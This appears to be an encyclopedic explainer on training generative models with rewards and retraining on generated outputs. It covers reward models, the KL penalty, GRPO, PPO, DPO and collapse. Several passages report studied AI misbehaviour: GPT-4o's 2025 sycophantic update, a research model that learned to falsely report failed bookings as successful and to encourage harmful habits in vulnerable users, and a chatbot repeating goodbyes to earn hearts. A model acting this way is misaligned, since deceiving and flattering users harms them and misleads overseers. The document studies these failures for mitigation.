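# Steering generative models by rewarding and penalising their outputs and by retraining on generated works

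## The two ways of changing a trained generative model

A generative model produces new text, images, music or other material resembling its training examples. After training a model, its developers can use its outputs to change it in two ways. They can score the outputs and adjust the model to produce more of what scored well and less of what scored badly. They can also add outputs to a training set and train the model, or its successor, to reproduce them. Developers usually combine the two methods. Both can narrow the range of what a model produces, and repeated use can carry a small fault from one version into the next.

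*Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) defines a generative model in terms of probability. The training data come from an unknown probability distribution, in which some things are common and others rare. A generative model mimics this distribution, so its samples look as if they came from the same source. A language model does this with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a number for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one (Lambert, *Course Prereqs*). The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. All the possible answers to a prompt, with their probabilities, make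 up the model's output distribution for that prompt. This distribution is far too large to write out for a real model, but both methods work by changing it.

### What pretraining supplies

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model practises predicting the next token across a huge body of text, and from this it acquires its fluency and most of its knowledge of the world. In *Lecture 1* of a course on the later stages, Lambert says this text usually amounts to between 5 trillion and more than 50 trillion tokens from web pages, books, code and documents. Laboratories gather and filter ten to twenty times more than they use.

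Pretraining produces a model that continues text, which is often not what a person wants. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model (the model straight after pretraining) of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. The OpenAI paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model that imitates web text well will also reproduce its errors and abuse.

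There is some disagreement about how deeply later training changes a model. Lambert quotes a 2023 paper, *LIMA*, which held that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. That description fits early chatbots better than recent models, which are also trained on problems with checkable answers and get better at solving them.

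### Imitating answers and scoring answers

The simpler method is fine-tuning on examples, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts, pair each with an answer they would like to see, and train the model to raise the probability of that answer token by token. The model is still trained to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the data is different and only the answer's tokens count towards the training signal, while the prompt serves as context. The answers don't have to be written by people.

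In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model according to the scores, so no example answer is needed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models by taking a pretrained base model, fine-tuning it on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, and then running RL, which makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The score is the reward, and a low or negative reward acts as a penalty. For a mathematics problem, a program can compute the reward by checking the answer. No program can do this for a joke or a piece of advice, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They use comparisons because,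 as Lambert points out, it is easy to say which of two poems is better but hard to write a masterpiece.

A reward model is only an approximation, though, and a language model trained hard to score well can end up producing long or flattering answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model from before this training, called the reference model, and subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from it. The training then aims to maximise the average reward minus β (beta) times the distance from the reference model. The larger the weight β, the less the model changes in pursuit of reward. The algorithms used to adjust the model vary, but most involve this trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the reference model.

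### Four coffee jokes

The distance in that objective is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), and a very small model makes it easier to grasp. Suppose that a model, asked for a joke about coffee, has just four possible answers:

| Joke | Probability | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | good |
| B | 0.30 | good |
| C | 0.15 | good |
| D | 0.05 | bad |

A, B and C are equally good, so the sensible change is to remove D and share its 0.05 among them in proportion to their current probabilities. The new probabilities are 0.526, 0.316, 0.158 and 0.

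To find the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old, take each answer, divide its new probability by its old one, take the natural logarithm, multiply by the new probability, and add up the results:

KL(new ‖ reference) = Σ new × ln(new / reference)

Here the probability of every surviving joke has grown by the same factor, 1/0.95, and D contributes nothing because its new probability is zero. The sum is ln(1/0.95), or about 0.051 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 would give the result in bits.

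Now suppose that training had overshot and left a model that tells only joke A, the reference model's most common joke. The divergence is ln(1/0.50), or 0.693 nats, which is exactly one bit. If the model told only joke D, which the reference model tells one time in twenty, the divergence would be ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats. A divergence of 0.05 nats is a small change by comparison.

The model that lost only D and the model that produces only A earn the same average reward, because both produce only good jokes. Their scores differ only in the KL penalty, which is more than thirteen times as large for the model that produces only A. The penalty also depends on the order of the two distributions. Reinforcement learning normally uses the direction shown above, in which the penalty is small for dropping an unlikely answer and large for adopting one. In the opposite direction, from the reference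 to the new model, removing D gives an infinite divergence because the calculation divides by zero.

### Where the two methods meet

A developer can reach the same trimmed distribution without reinforcement learning. If the developer draws 1,000 jokes from the original model, about 500 will be As, 300 Bs, 150 Cs and 50 Ds. The developer then scores them all, discards the Ds and fine-tunes the model on the remaining 950. If the model reproduces the proportions of its new training set exactly, it will tell A with probability 500/950, which is again 0.526.

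Curation means selecting some generated outputs and discarding the rest. In one form of it, called rejection sampling, the model usually writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the best. Lambert names Llama 2 and DeepSeek R1 as models whose training included such a stage, and treats rejection sampling as another way to pursue the same objective as reinforcement learning. One practical difference is that rejection sampling trains the model only on the good answers, whereas reinforcement learning can also directly penalise bad ones.

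The two methods overlap beyond this one recipe, because scored and curated outputs are now common training data. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, developers could train a leading model with about 10,000 good examples written by people. According to Lambert's *Lecture 2*, they now mostly have a strong language model write the answers, and often variations on the prompts, but still need human writing for tasks that are new to the models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, lists preference data, user feedback and AI-generated text and images among its training materials, and states that Anthropic models not on the market generated some of the synthetic data. The summary gives no proportions, but it confirms that one model's outputs are used to train another, and that some of those outputs come from models outsiders cannot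 examine.

### The order of work

Together, the two methods form a cycle. Real projects run some stages in parallel or repeat them, but the stages depend on one another in the following order.

1. Collect scores. People, checking programs or a reward model judge the outputs, and in the example they mark D as the bad joke.
2. Adjust the model, by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on the answers that scored well.
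3. Check its variety. The average score cannot reveal that B and C have disappeared, so someone has to draw many answers to the same prompt and compare them.
4. Choose outputs to reuse. A rule that keeps every good joke preserves the proportions among A, B and C, while a rule that keeps only the most familiar one does not.
5. Assemble the next training set, mixing the chosen outputs with material that people made.
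6. Watch for drift, which is the gradual movement of a model's behaviour away from its starting point over rounds of training or model versions.

Drift becomes visible only after several repetitions of the cycle. Each new round of scoring-based training may use the latest version as its reference model, in which case the KL penalty limits how far the model moves in that round, but not how far it has moved since the first. A habit can also spread through the training set. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case, in which a reward for playful style led to a surplus of goblin metaphors across several models.

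### Mode collapse and model collapse

Two of the failures that the cycle can produce have nearly the same name. The first, mode collapse, occurs when a single model concentrates its outputs on one or a few answers where many would be acceptable. A mode is a peak in the output distribution, an answer more probable than its neighbours. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that received five separate requests for a coffee joke and gave the same pun about coffee getting mugged each time. In the paper's tests, a model asked to name a US state answered California 95% of the time.

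Repetition alone does not prove collapse, because software that always picks the most probable token will return the same joke however varied the model's distribution is. When the software draws at random, five identical answers are strong evidence of collapse, since the four-joke model would produce joke A five times in a row in only about 3% of trials.

Recent papers still report this problem. *PRISM* (2026) describes language models after post-training (the stages after pretraining) as concentrating on a small set of familiar meanings. It points out that this also hinders reinforcement learning, because a model that keeps repeating one solution produces nothing new to reward. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites work in which models trained to follow instructions gave a single answer when asked for a random draw, and their outputs became more concentrated at every stage of post-training.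 The same models could correctly describe the distribution they failed to sample from, which suggests that training had changed their outputs more than their knowledge.

Model collapse, by contrast, happens over a succession of models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use the term for a degenerative process in which each generation's outputs contaminate the next generation's training data. In the early stage, the models lose the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In the late stage, they converge on a distribution that looks little like the original and often has far less variety.

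A model can lose answers through chance alone, without any reward. Suppose a developer draws only ten jokes from the four-joke model and trains its successor on those ten alone. The chance that C is missing from the ten is 0.85 to the tenth power, about 20%. If it is missing, a successor that copies its training set exactly will never produce C, and neither will any model trained on that successor's jokes. Larger samples slow this loss but don't prevent it. Shumailov and colleagues show that under these idealised conditions, with a fixed sample size and no other data, the succession must eventually reach a model with a single answer, and that the chance of ending on a given answer equals its original probability. The coffee-joke models would therefore end on A half the time and on D, the bad joke, one time in twenty. The absence of other data matters a lot to this result. *Recursive Learning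 Without Collapse* (2025) describes later work that avoided the collapse by training each generation on the original data together with all the generated data so far.

The late stage of model collapse can look just like mode collapse to a user, who gets the same joke each time in both cases, but a change of prompt is more likely to fix mode collapse. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five coffee jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke, they got jokes about espresso, lattes and cold brew, so the alternatives were still in the model. A new prompt is unlikely to bring back an answer that dropped out of the training data several model generations ago. Both failures are forms of homogenisation, the broader term for outputs becoming more alike, whether within one model, across models or among the people who use them.

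When scoring makes some outputs rare, retraining is also more likely to lose them. Suppose scoring has left a model that tells joke A with probability 0.98 and jokes B and C with probability 0.01 each. A training set of 100 of its jokes has a 37% chance of lacking C, compared with less than one in ten million for 100 jokes from the original model.

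## Deciding which outputs count as good or bad

The cycle begins with scoring the outputs. In the coffee example, joke D was obviously the bad one, but the developer of a real model has to choose who or what judges the outputs. Training then makes the kinds of output that score highly more likely, including ones nobody meant to reward.

### Where the scores come from

Raters usually judge jokes, advice and other open-ended work by comparing two outputs, and they agree on these comparisons more easily than on scores. Two people may disagree about whether a joke deserves six or eight out of ten and still agree that it is better than another one. However, Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, reports that raters often disagree so much about harder tasks, such as complex reasoning and code, that it limits what a reward model can learn from their choices. Raters also tend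 to favour familiar wording.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let developers collect users' judgments without paying for them. But few people press the buttons, each press rates a single answer without comparing it to another, and some users press them mischievously. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied a similar signal in Meta's chatbot and found that users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand. The hearts did carry some information about lasting satisfaction. New users whose first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, so they don't show that earning more hearts would bring people back.

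An AI judge is a language model that uses written criteria (a rubric) to score an answer or pick the better of two. It is cheaper and faster than a person. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work in which strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat. Newer judges do very well on questions with a settled answer, but less well on open conversation. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the reference labels 95.6% of the time on RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is the designated winner, but 84.9% of the time on the chat questions of MT-Bench. Its Cohen's kappa on MT-Bench, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was only 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement.

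AI judges also have biases. Song lists preferences for answers from the judge's own model family, longer answers and whichever answer comes first. Developers can use a judge from another family, correct for length and swap the order of the answers. Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading judges from different companies made many of the same mistakes, so six of them supplied about as much independent evidence as two. Adding five open-weight judges, which anyone can download, raised the figure to almost four.

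Automatic checks of whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests use few resources and give consistent results, and an output's charm doesn't affect those results. But they cover only what the program is written to check. For example, a program can confirm that an essay avoids the letter u, as the user asked, without detecting that the essay is very bad.

Some products collect judgments without asking users for them. An image generator may offer four pictures and let the user enlarge one. Developers can count that choice as three comparisons, each won by the enlarged picture, and can also use such choices to select training data. Han and colleagues mention other such signals, including whether a user continues the conversation and whether the user returns the next day. This behaviour can be hard to interpret, since somebody may enlarge a picture to inspect a six-fingered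 hand, or continue a conversation because the first answer was wrong.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

A comparison only records which of two answers won, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. Most developers get from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a reward r, and that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

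P(A preferred to D) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(D)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(D)))

Suppose joke A has a reward of 1 and joke D a reward of 0. The formula predicts that people will prefer A with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718/3.718, or about 73% of the time. Rewards of 6 and 5 would give the same result, because only the gap matters. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 2 means that people prefer the joke with the higher reward 88% of the time. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from people's choices. If people prefer A to D 90% of the time, the gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

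Lambert calls the model a useful approximation rather than a law of nature. The model leaves out disagreement between groups of raters. If half the raters always prefer puns and the other half always prefer dry jokes, the two kinds of joke win equally often and get the same reward, just as they would if no rater had a preference.

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and fit it with a new final layer that outputs one number when it reaches the end of an answer. They then run both answers from a comparison through it and compute a loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

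loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over many thousands of pairs. Developers usually go through the pairs only once, so that the model doesn't memorise them. Thumbs and hearts don't come in pairs, so Han and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the probability that an answer would get a heart. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%.

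### How accurate reward models are

The standard test of a reward model checks whether it gives the best answer the highest score. The original RewardBench used pairs of answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The *RewardBench* page in Stanford AIMS's catalogue of AI tests now lists it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is harder. It offers four answers, only one of them correct, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%, and it takes most of its 1,865 prompts from unpublished conversations with chatbots. The best reward model in the paper averaged 84.1, scoring 98.4 at picking out answers that stay on topic but only 66.3 at checking whether answers follow precise instructions.

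One part of RewardBench 2 bears directly on variety because it uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than any gap among the correct ones. Training with a reward model that fails this test could push a model towards answering "red" every time. The reward model with the highest overall score on the benchmark scored 81.2 on this part.

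Accuracy is lower when the standard is human preference. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs of outputs where people had a clear preference. A proprietary model picked the preferred output in 73.9% of coding pairs and 87.5% of mathematics pairs. A public model did so in 57.3% and 70.8%, so it was not much better than chance on coding. The samples were small, with 195 coding pairs and 120 mathematics pairs.

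A reward model's high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good training results either. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark predicted results well when reward models were used to pick the best of 16 answers (a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models). But when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 led to similar results, and some high scorers barely helped because they came from a different base model than the one being trained. A developer therefore has to test a reward model on the model it is meant to train.

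### Adding several signals together

Developers rarely rely on one signal. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The simplest way to combine signals is to multiply each by a weight and add the results:

total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0 for accuracy and 2 for approval. With weights of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on approval, the candid reply wins by 0.7 to 0.6. Changing only the weights, to 0.6 and 0.4, makes the flattering reply win by 0.8 to 0.6. The scale of each signal matters as much as its weight, since doubling all the approval scores has the same effect as doubling the weight on approval.

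Adding a new signal can weaken the old ones even if their weights don't change, because the KL penalty limits how far the model can move from the reference model, and part of that movement now goes towards the new signal. Han and colleagues measured this trade-off by training three versions of a Llama 3 model with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. The helpfulness scores below come from a reward model in offline tests. The changes in hearts come from live users, who sent each version at least a million prompts.

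| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise was small in absolute terms, from about 1 to 1.28 hearts per thousand messages. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't left, because messages with "bye" were twice as likely to have a heart in the training data. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is already high, because in a plain weighted sum a high heart score can make up for a low helpfulness score.

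### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a much more public failure with user approval in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that included fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). The company's account gives no weights for the reward signals and describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed.

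Results were generally good in the offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, and in the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and several were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave the good test results more weight than the expert testers' concerns.

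The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short first statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. A fuller account on 2 May said that the decision to launch was wrong.

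OpenAI then changed its launch process so that behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. The company said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would announce even subtle changes and their known limitations.

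OpenAI's A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. They measure users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so OpenAI was partly evaluating the update with the same kind of signal it had used in training. A model that had learned to please users would probably pass.

### Checks before adopting a new signal

The episode suggests some checks for any developer who wants to add a signal.

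1. Look for bad answers that the signal would reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took prompts in which a user suggests something false and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. A developer can run this check before any training.
2. Train versions with the new signal at several weights, including zero, and keep everything else the same.
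3. Test the whole update as well as each change in it, since harmless changes can add up to a harmful one.
4. Track every older reward separately. A rising total can hide a falling accuracy score.
5. Evaluate the result with measures that played no part in the training, including a direct test for the failure that the first check brought to light.
6. Decide in advance who can stop a launch because of testers' impressions, and keep the old version ready to restore.

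### Does rewarding approval produce flattery?

Which outputs count as good or bad depends on what people approve of. Shapira and colleagues analysed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and found that training makes a model endorse more false beliefs when, among the answers it already tends to give, those that agree with the user's false belief receive higher rewards on average than those that correct it. Training has the opposite effect when the correcting answers receive higher rewards. This rule holds for light training, but under heavier training a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can reverse it. In their experiments, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on prompts where agreement was rewarded more and reduced it on the rest.

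Some months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how badly training on user feedback could go. The researchers trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to claim that failed flight bookings had succeeded, because admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in the users who rewarded this, even when they were only 2% of the total, and to give everyone else sound advice. It identified the vulnerable users from clues in their background. Standard sycophancy tests often showed little or no change. The researchers built the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real users would do so, but it does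 show that an average over all users can miss serious harm to a few.

Evidence from real people shows milder effects. Rewarding heart reactions at Meta mostly produced a more cheerful tone, though the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people tend to like an excited manner but not an obsequious one, so rewarding approval may encourage enthusiasm more than grovelling.

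In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one in three collections of human comparisons. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew its raters from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. A developer could therefore get quite different rewards by asking different people the same question.

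Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then picked 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy and trained a small Llama model on a rubric for each. On average, these models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics for the opposite values. With randomly chosen values, the difference went in either direction.

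Flattery also has sources other than approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training, using three tests. After fine-tuning on examples, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's largest rise on a test of agreement with users' opinions came from a later stage that rewarded checkable answers. But Yang and colleagues point out that leading models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Human approval may therefore have influenced those examples.

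*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviours that are often both called sycophancy. Models fresh from pretraining already shift towards an answer when the prompt says that a user or a professor favours it. They mostly don't abandon a stated answer when the user objects, but every model tested did so after later training. Neither study tested thumbs ratings from live users, so the results can't establish what went wrong with GPT-4o. They do suggest that removing a thumbs signal would still leave a good deal of sycophancy.

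## Turning scores into changes in the model

Training must turn each output's score into small changes to the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how likely each output is. With text, a developer can't directly calculate how changing the weights would change the score, because the model draws whole tokens, which can't be varied slightly. Reinforcement learning instead uses the output's probability, which changes smoothly with the weights.

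### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model under training, and the basic rule for updating it is the policy gradient. The rule raises the log-probability of an output in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline, and lowers it when the reward falls short:

change in weights = step size × (reward − baseline) × ∇ ln p(output | prompt)

The last term, the gradient, has one entry for every weight. Each entry is the rate at which the output's log-probability changes as that weight alone increases. Adding the gradient to the weights makes the output more likely, and subtracting it makes the output less likely. The advantage, which is the reward minus the baseline, determines whether the gradient is added or subtracted and by how much. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the software can compute each token's contribution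 separately.

The baseline makes training less erratic. Suppose joke A has a reward of 6 and joke D a reward of 5. Without a baseline, every draw of D would make D more likely, and A would become more likely than D only over many draws. With a baseline of 5.5, the first draw of D makes D less likely. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues note in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) that subtracting a baseline reduces the variance of the updates without changing which model is best.

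The rule favours outputs that are already common. Suppose the four-joke model has one adjustable weight per joke, the good jokes earn 1, D earns 0, and the baseline is the average reward of 0.95. One update with a step size of 1, averaged over all possible draws, changes the probabilities from 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to about 0.505, 0.300, 0.149 and 0.047. A gains more than D loses, and C becomes slightly rarer even though it earned the full reward, because the model draws A most often and A's weight therefore increases the most. In a real model the jokes share weights and the figures would differ, but good outputs might still not keep their proportions.

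### Comparing outputs within a group

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets its baseline from the model's other answers to the same prompt. The model generates a group of outputs, something scores them, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a mathematics question four times, and a checking program scores the answers 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +1.73, and each wrong answer's would have been −0.58. The update therefore reinforces a rare success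 more strongly than a common one.

In the basic version, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the correct opening lines of a wrong solution become less likely along with the mistake. The DeepSeekMath team also tried scoring each step of the reasoning, which worked better in its experiments.

When every answer in a group gets the same score, whether 0 or 1, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so only the KL penalty can change the weights. This happens often when a prompt is very easy or very hard. In the joke example, 81% of groups of four contain no D, so they give the model no signal about its bad joke. With 64 jokes per group, the number of answers per question in *DeepSeekMath*, the figure drops to about 4%. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) avoided wasted updates by collecting samples with non-zero advantages until there were enough for a full batch.

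Nearly equal scores cause a different problem. Rewards of 0.52, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small gap. If the rewards come from an imperfect reward model, the update may amplify noise. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that would remove prompts with such close scores. Before training their image generator, they had the base model produce a group of images for each candidate prompt, and kept the prompt only if the gap between the highest and lowest reward exceeded a threshold.

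The same division also helps when developers combine several rewards. Xu and colleagues normalised each reward within the group before applying the weights, so a reward's scale no longer affected its influence.

### Clipping, and what GRPO dropped from PPO

Generating outputs is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the samples come from a slightly outdated version of the model. The algorithm corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated it. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) notes that this correction becomes inaccurate when the two versions differ greatly.

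Clipping removes the incentive to move too far on one batch. For each token, training maximises the smaller of two quantities:

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

The clipped ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.30 when the model generated it. If its advantage is +1, the token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability reaches 0.36, a ratio of 1.2. If its advantage is −1, this happens when the probability falls to 0.24. Taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped quantities also lets training correct movement in the wrong direction. If a token with an advantage of −1 has become more likely, with a ratio of 1.5, the smaller quantity is the unclipped −1.5, so the gradient still lowers the token's probability.

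Even with clipping, the token's probability can pass 0.36, because updates for other tokens change the same weights. Clipping compares the current model with the version that generated the latest batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model, so clipping doesn't replace the penalty. DeepSeekMath made only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect.

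Clipping comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a 2017 method that became the standard algorithm for training language models on human feedback. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the reward from the prompt and the text so far. GRPO dropped the value model and uses the group's average instead. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this cuts the copies of the language model in memory from three to two, leaving the current model and the reference model. However, GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt. Another reason for the change, given in *DeepSeekMath*, is that a reward model usually scores only the finished answer, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token.

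PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly into the loss. Shah and colleagues found that this choice can change the outcome of training. Nobody can compute the KL divergence over every possible answer, so the software estimates it from samples, and an estimate that is right on average can still produce the wrong gradient. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with different combinations of estimate and placement. The simplest estimate, the logarithm of the ratio between the new and reference probabilities, gave the correct gradient and stable training when placed in the reward. In the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so it doesn't hold the model near the reference, and some runs became unstable. GRPO's usual estimate was stable in the loss, despite a biased gradient, but training collapsed when it was placed in the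 reward. Combinations with correct gradients also produced better models, both in mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. Two projects that report the same penalty coefficient β may therefore be applying quite different penalties.

### Learning from stored pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence. This objective has an exact solution:

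p_best(output) = p_ref(output) × e^(reward/β) / Z

Here p_ref is the probability under the reference model, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

reward = β × ln(p_best(output) / p_ref(output)) + β × ln Z

So a model's probabilities, compared with those of its reference model, imply a reward. Outputs that have become more likely have a higher implied reward than outputs that have become less likely. Z is practically impossible to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between their rewards, so Z cancels out. Rafailov and colleagues put the implied rewards into the loss that normally trains a reward model:

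loss = −ln σ(β × ln(p_new(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)) − β × ln(p_new(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the gap. Suppose people chose joke A over joke D, and β is 0.1. Before training, the new and reference models are identical, so both implied rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.693. If an update raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.52 and lowers that of D from 0.05 to 0.02, the implied rewards become 0.004 and −0.092, and the loss falls to 0.647.

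Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when, under the implied rewards, the rejected answer is more likely to rank above the chosen one. This probability starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns the pair, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

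DPO needs no separate reward model because the probability ratio replaces it, and it needs no new samples because the loss uses only the two stored answers. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which needs new samples from the current model for each update and several large models running at once. In the original tests, on language models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and dialogue.

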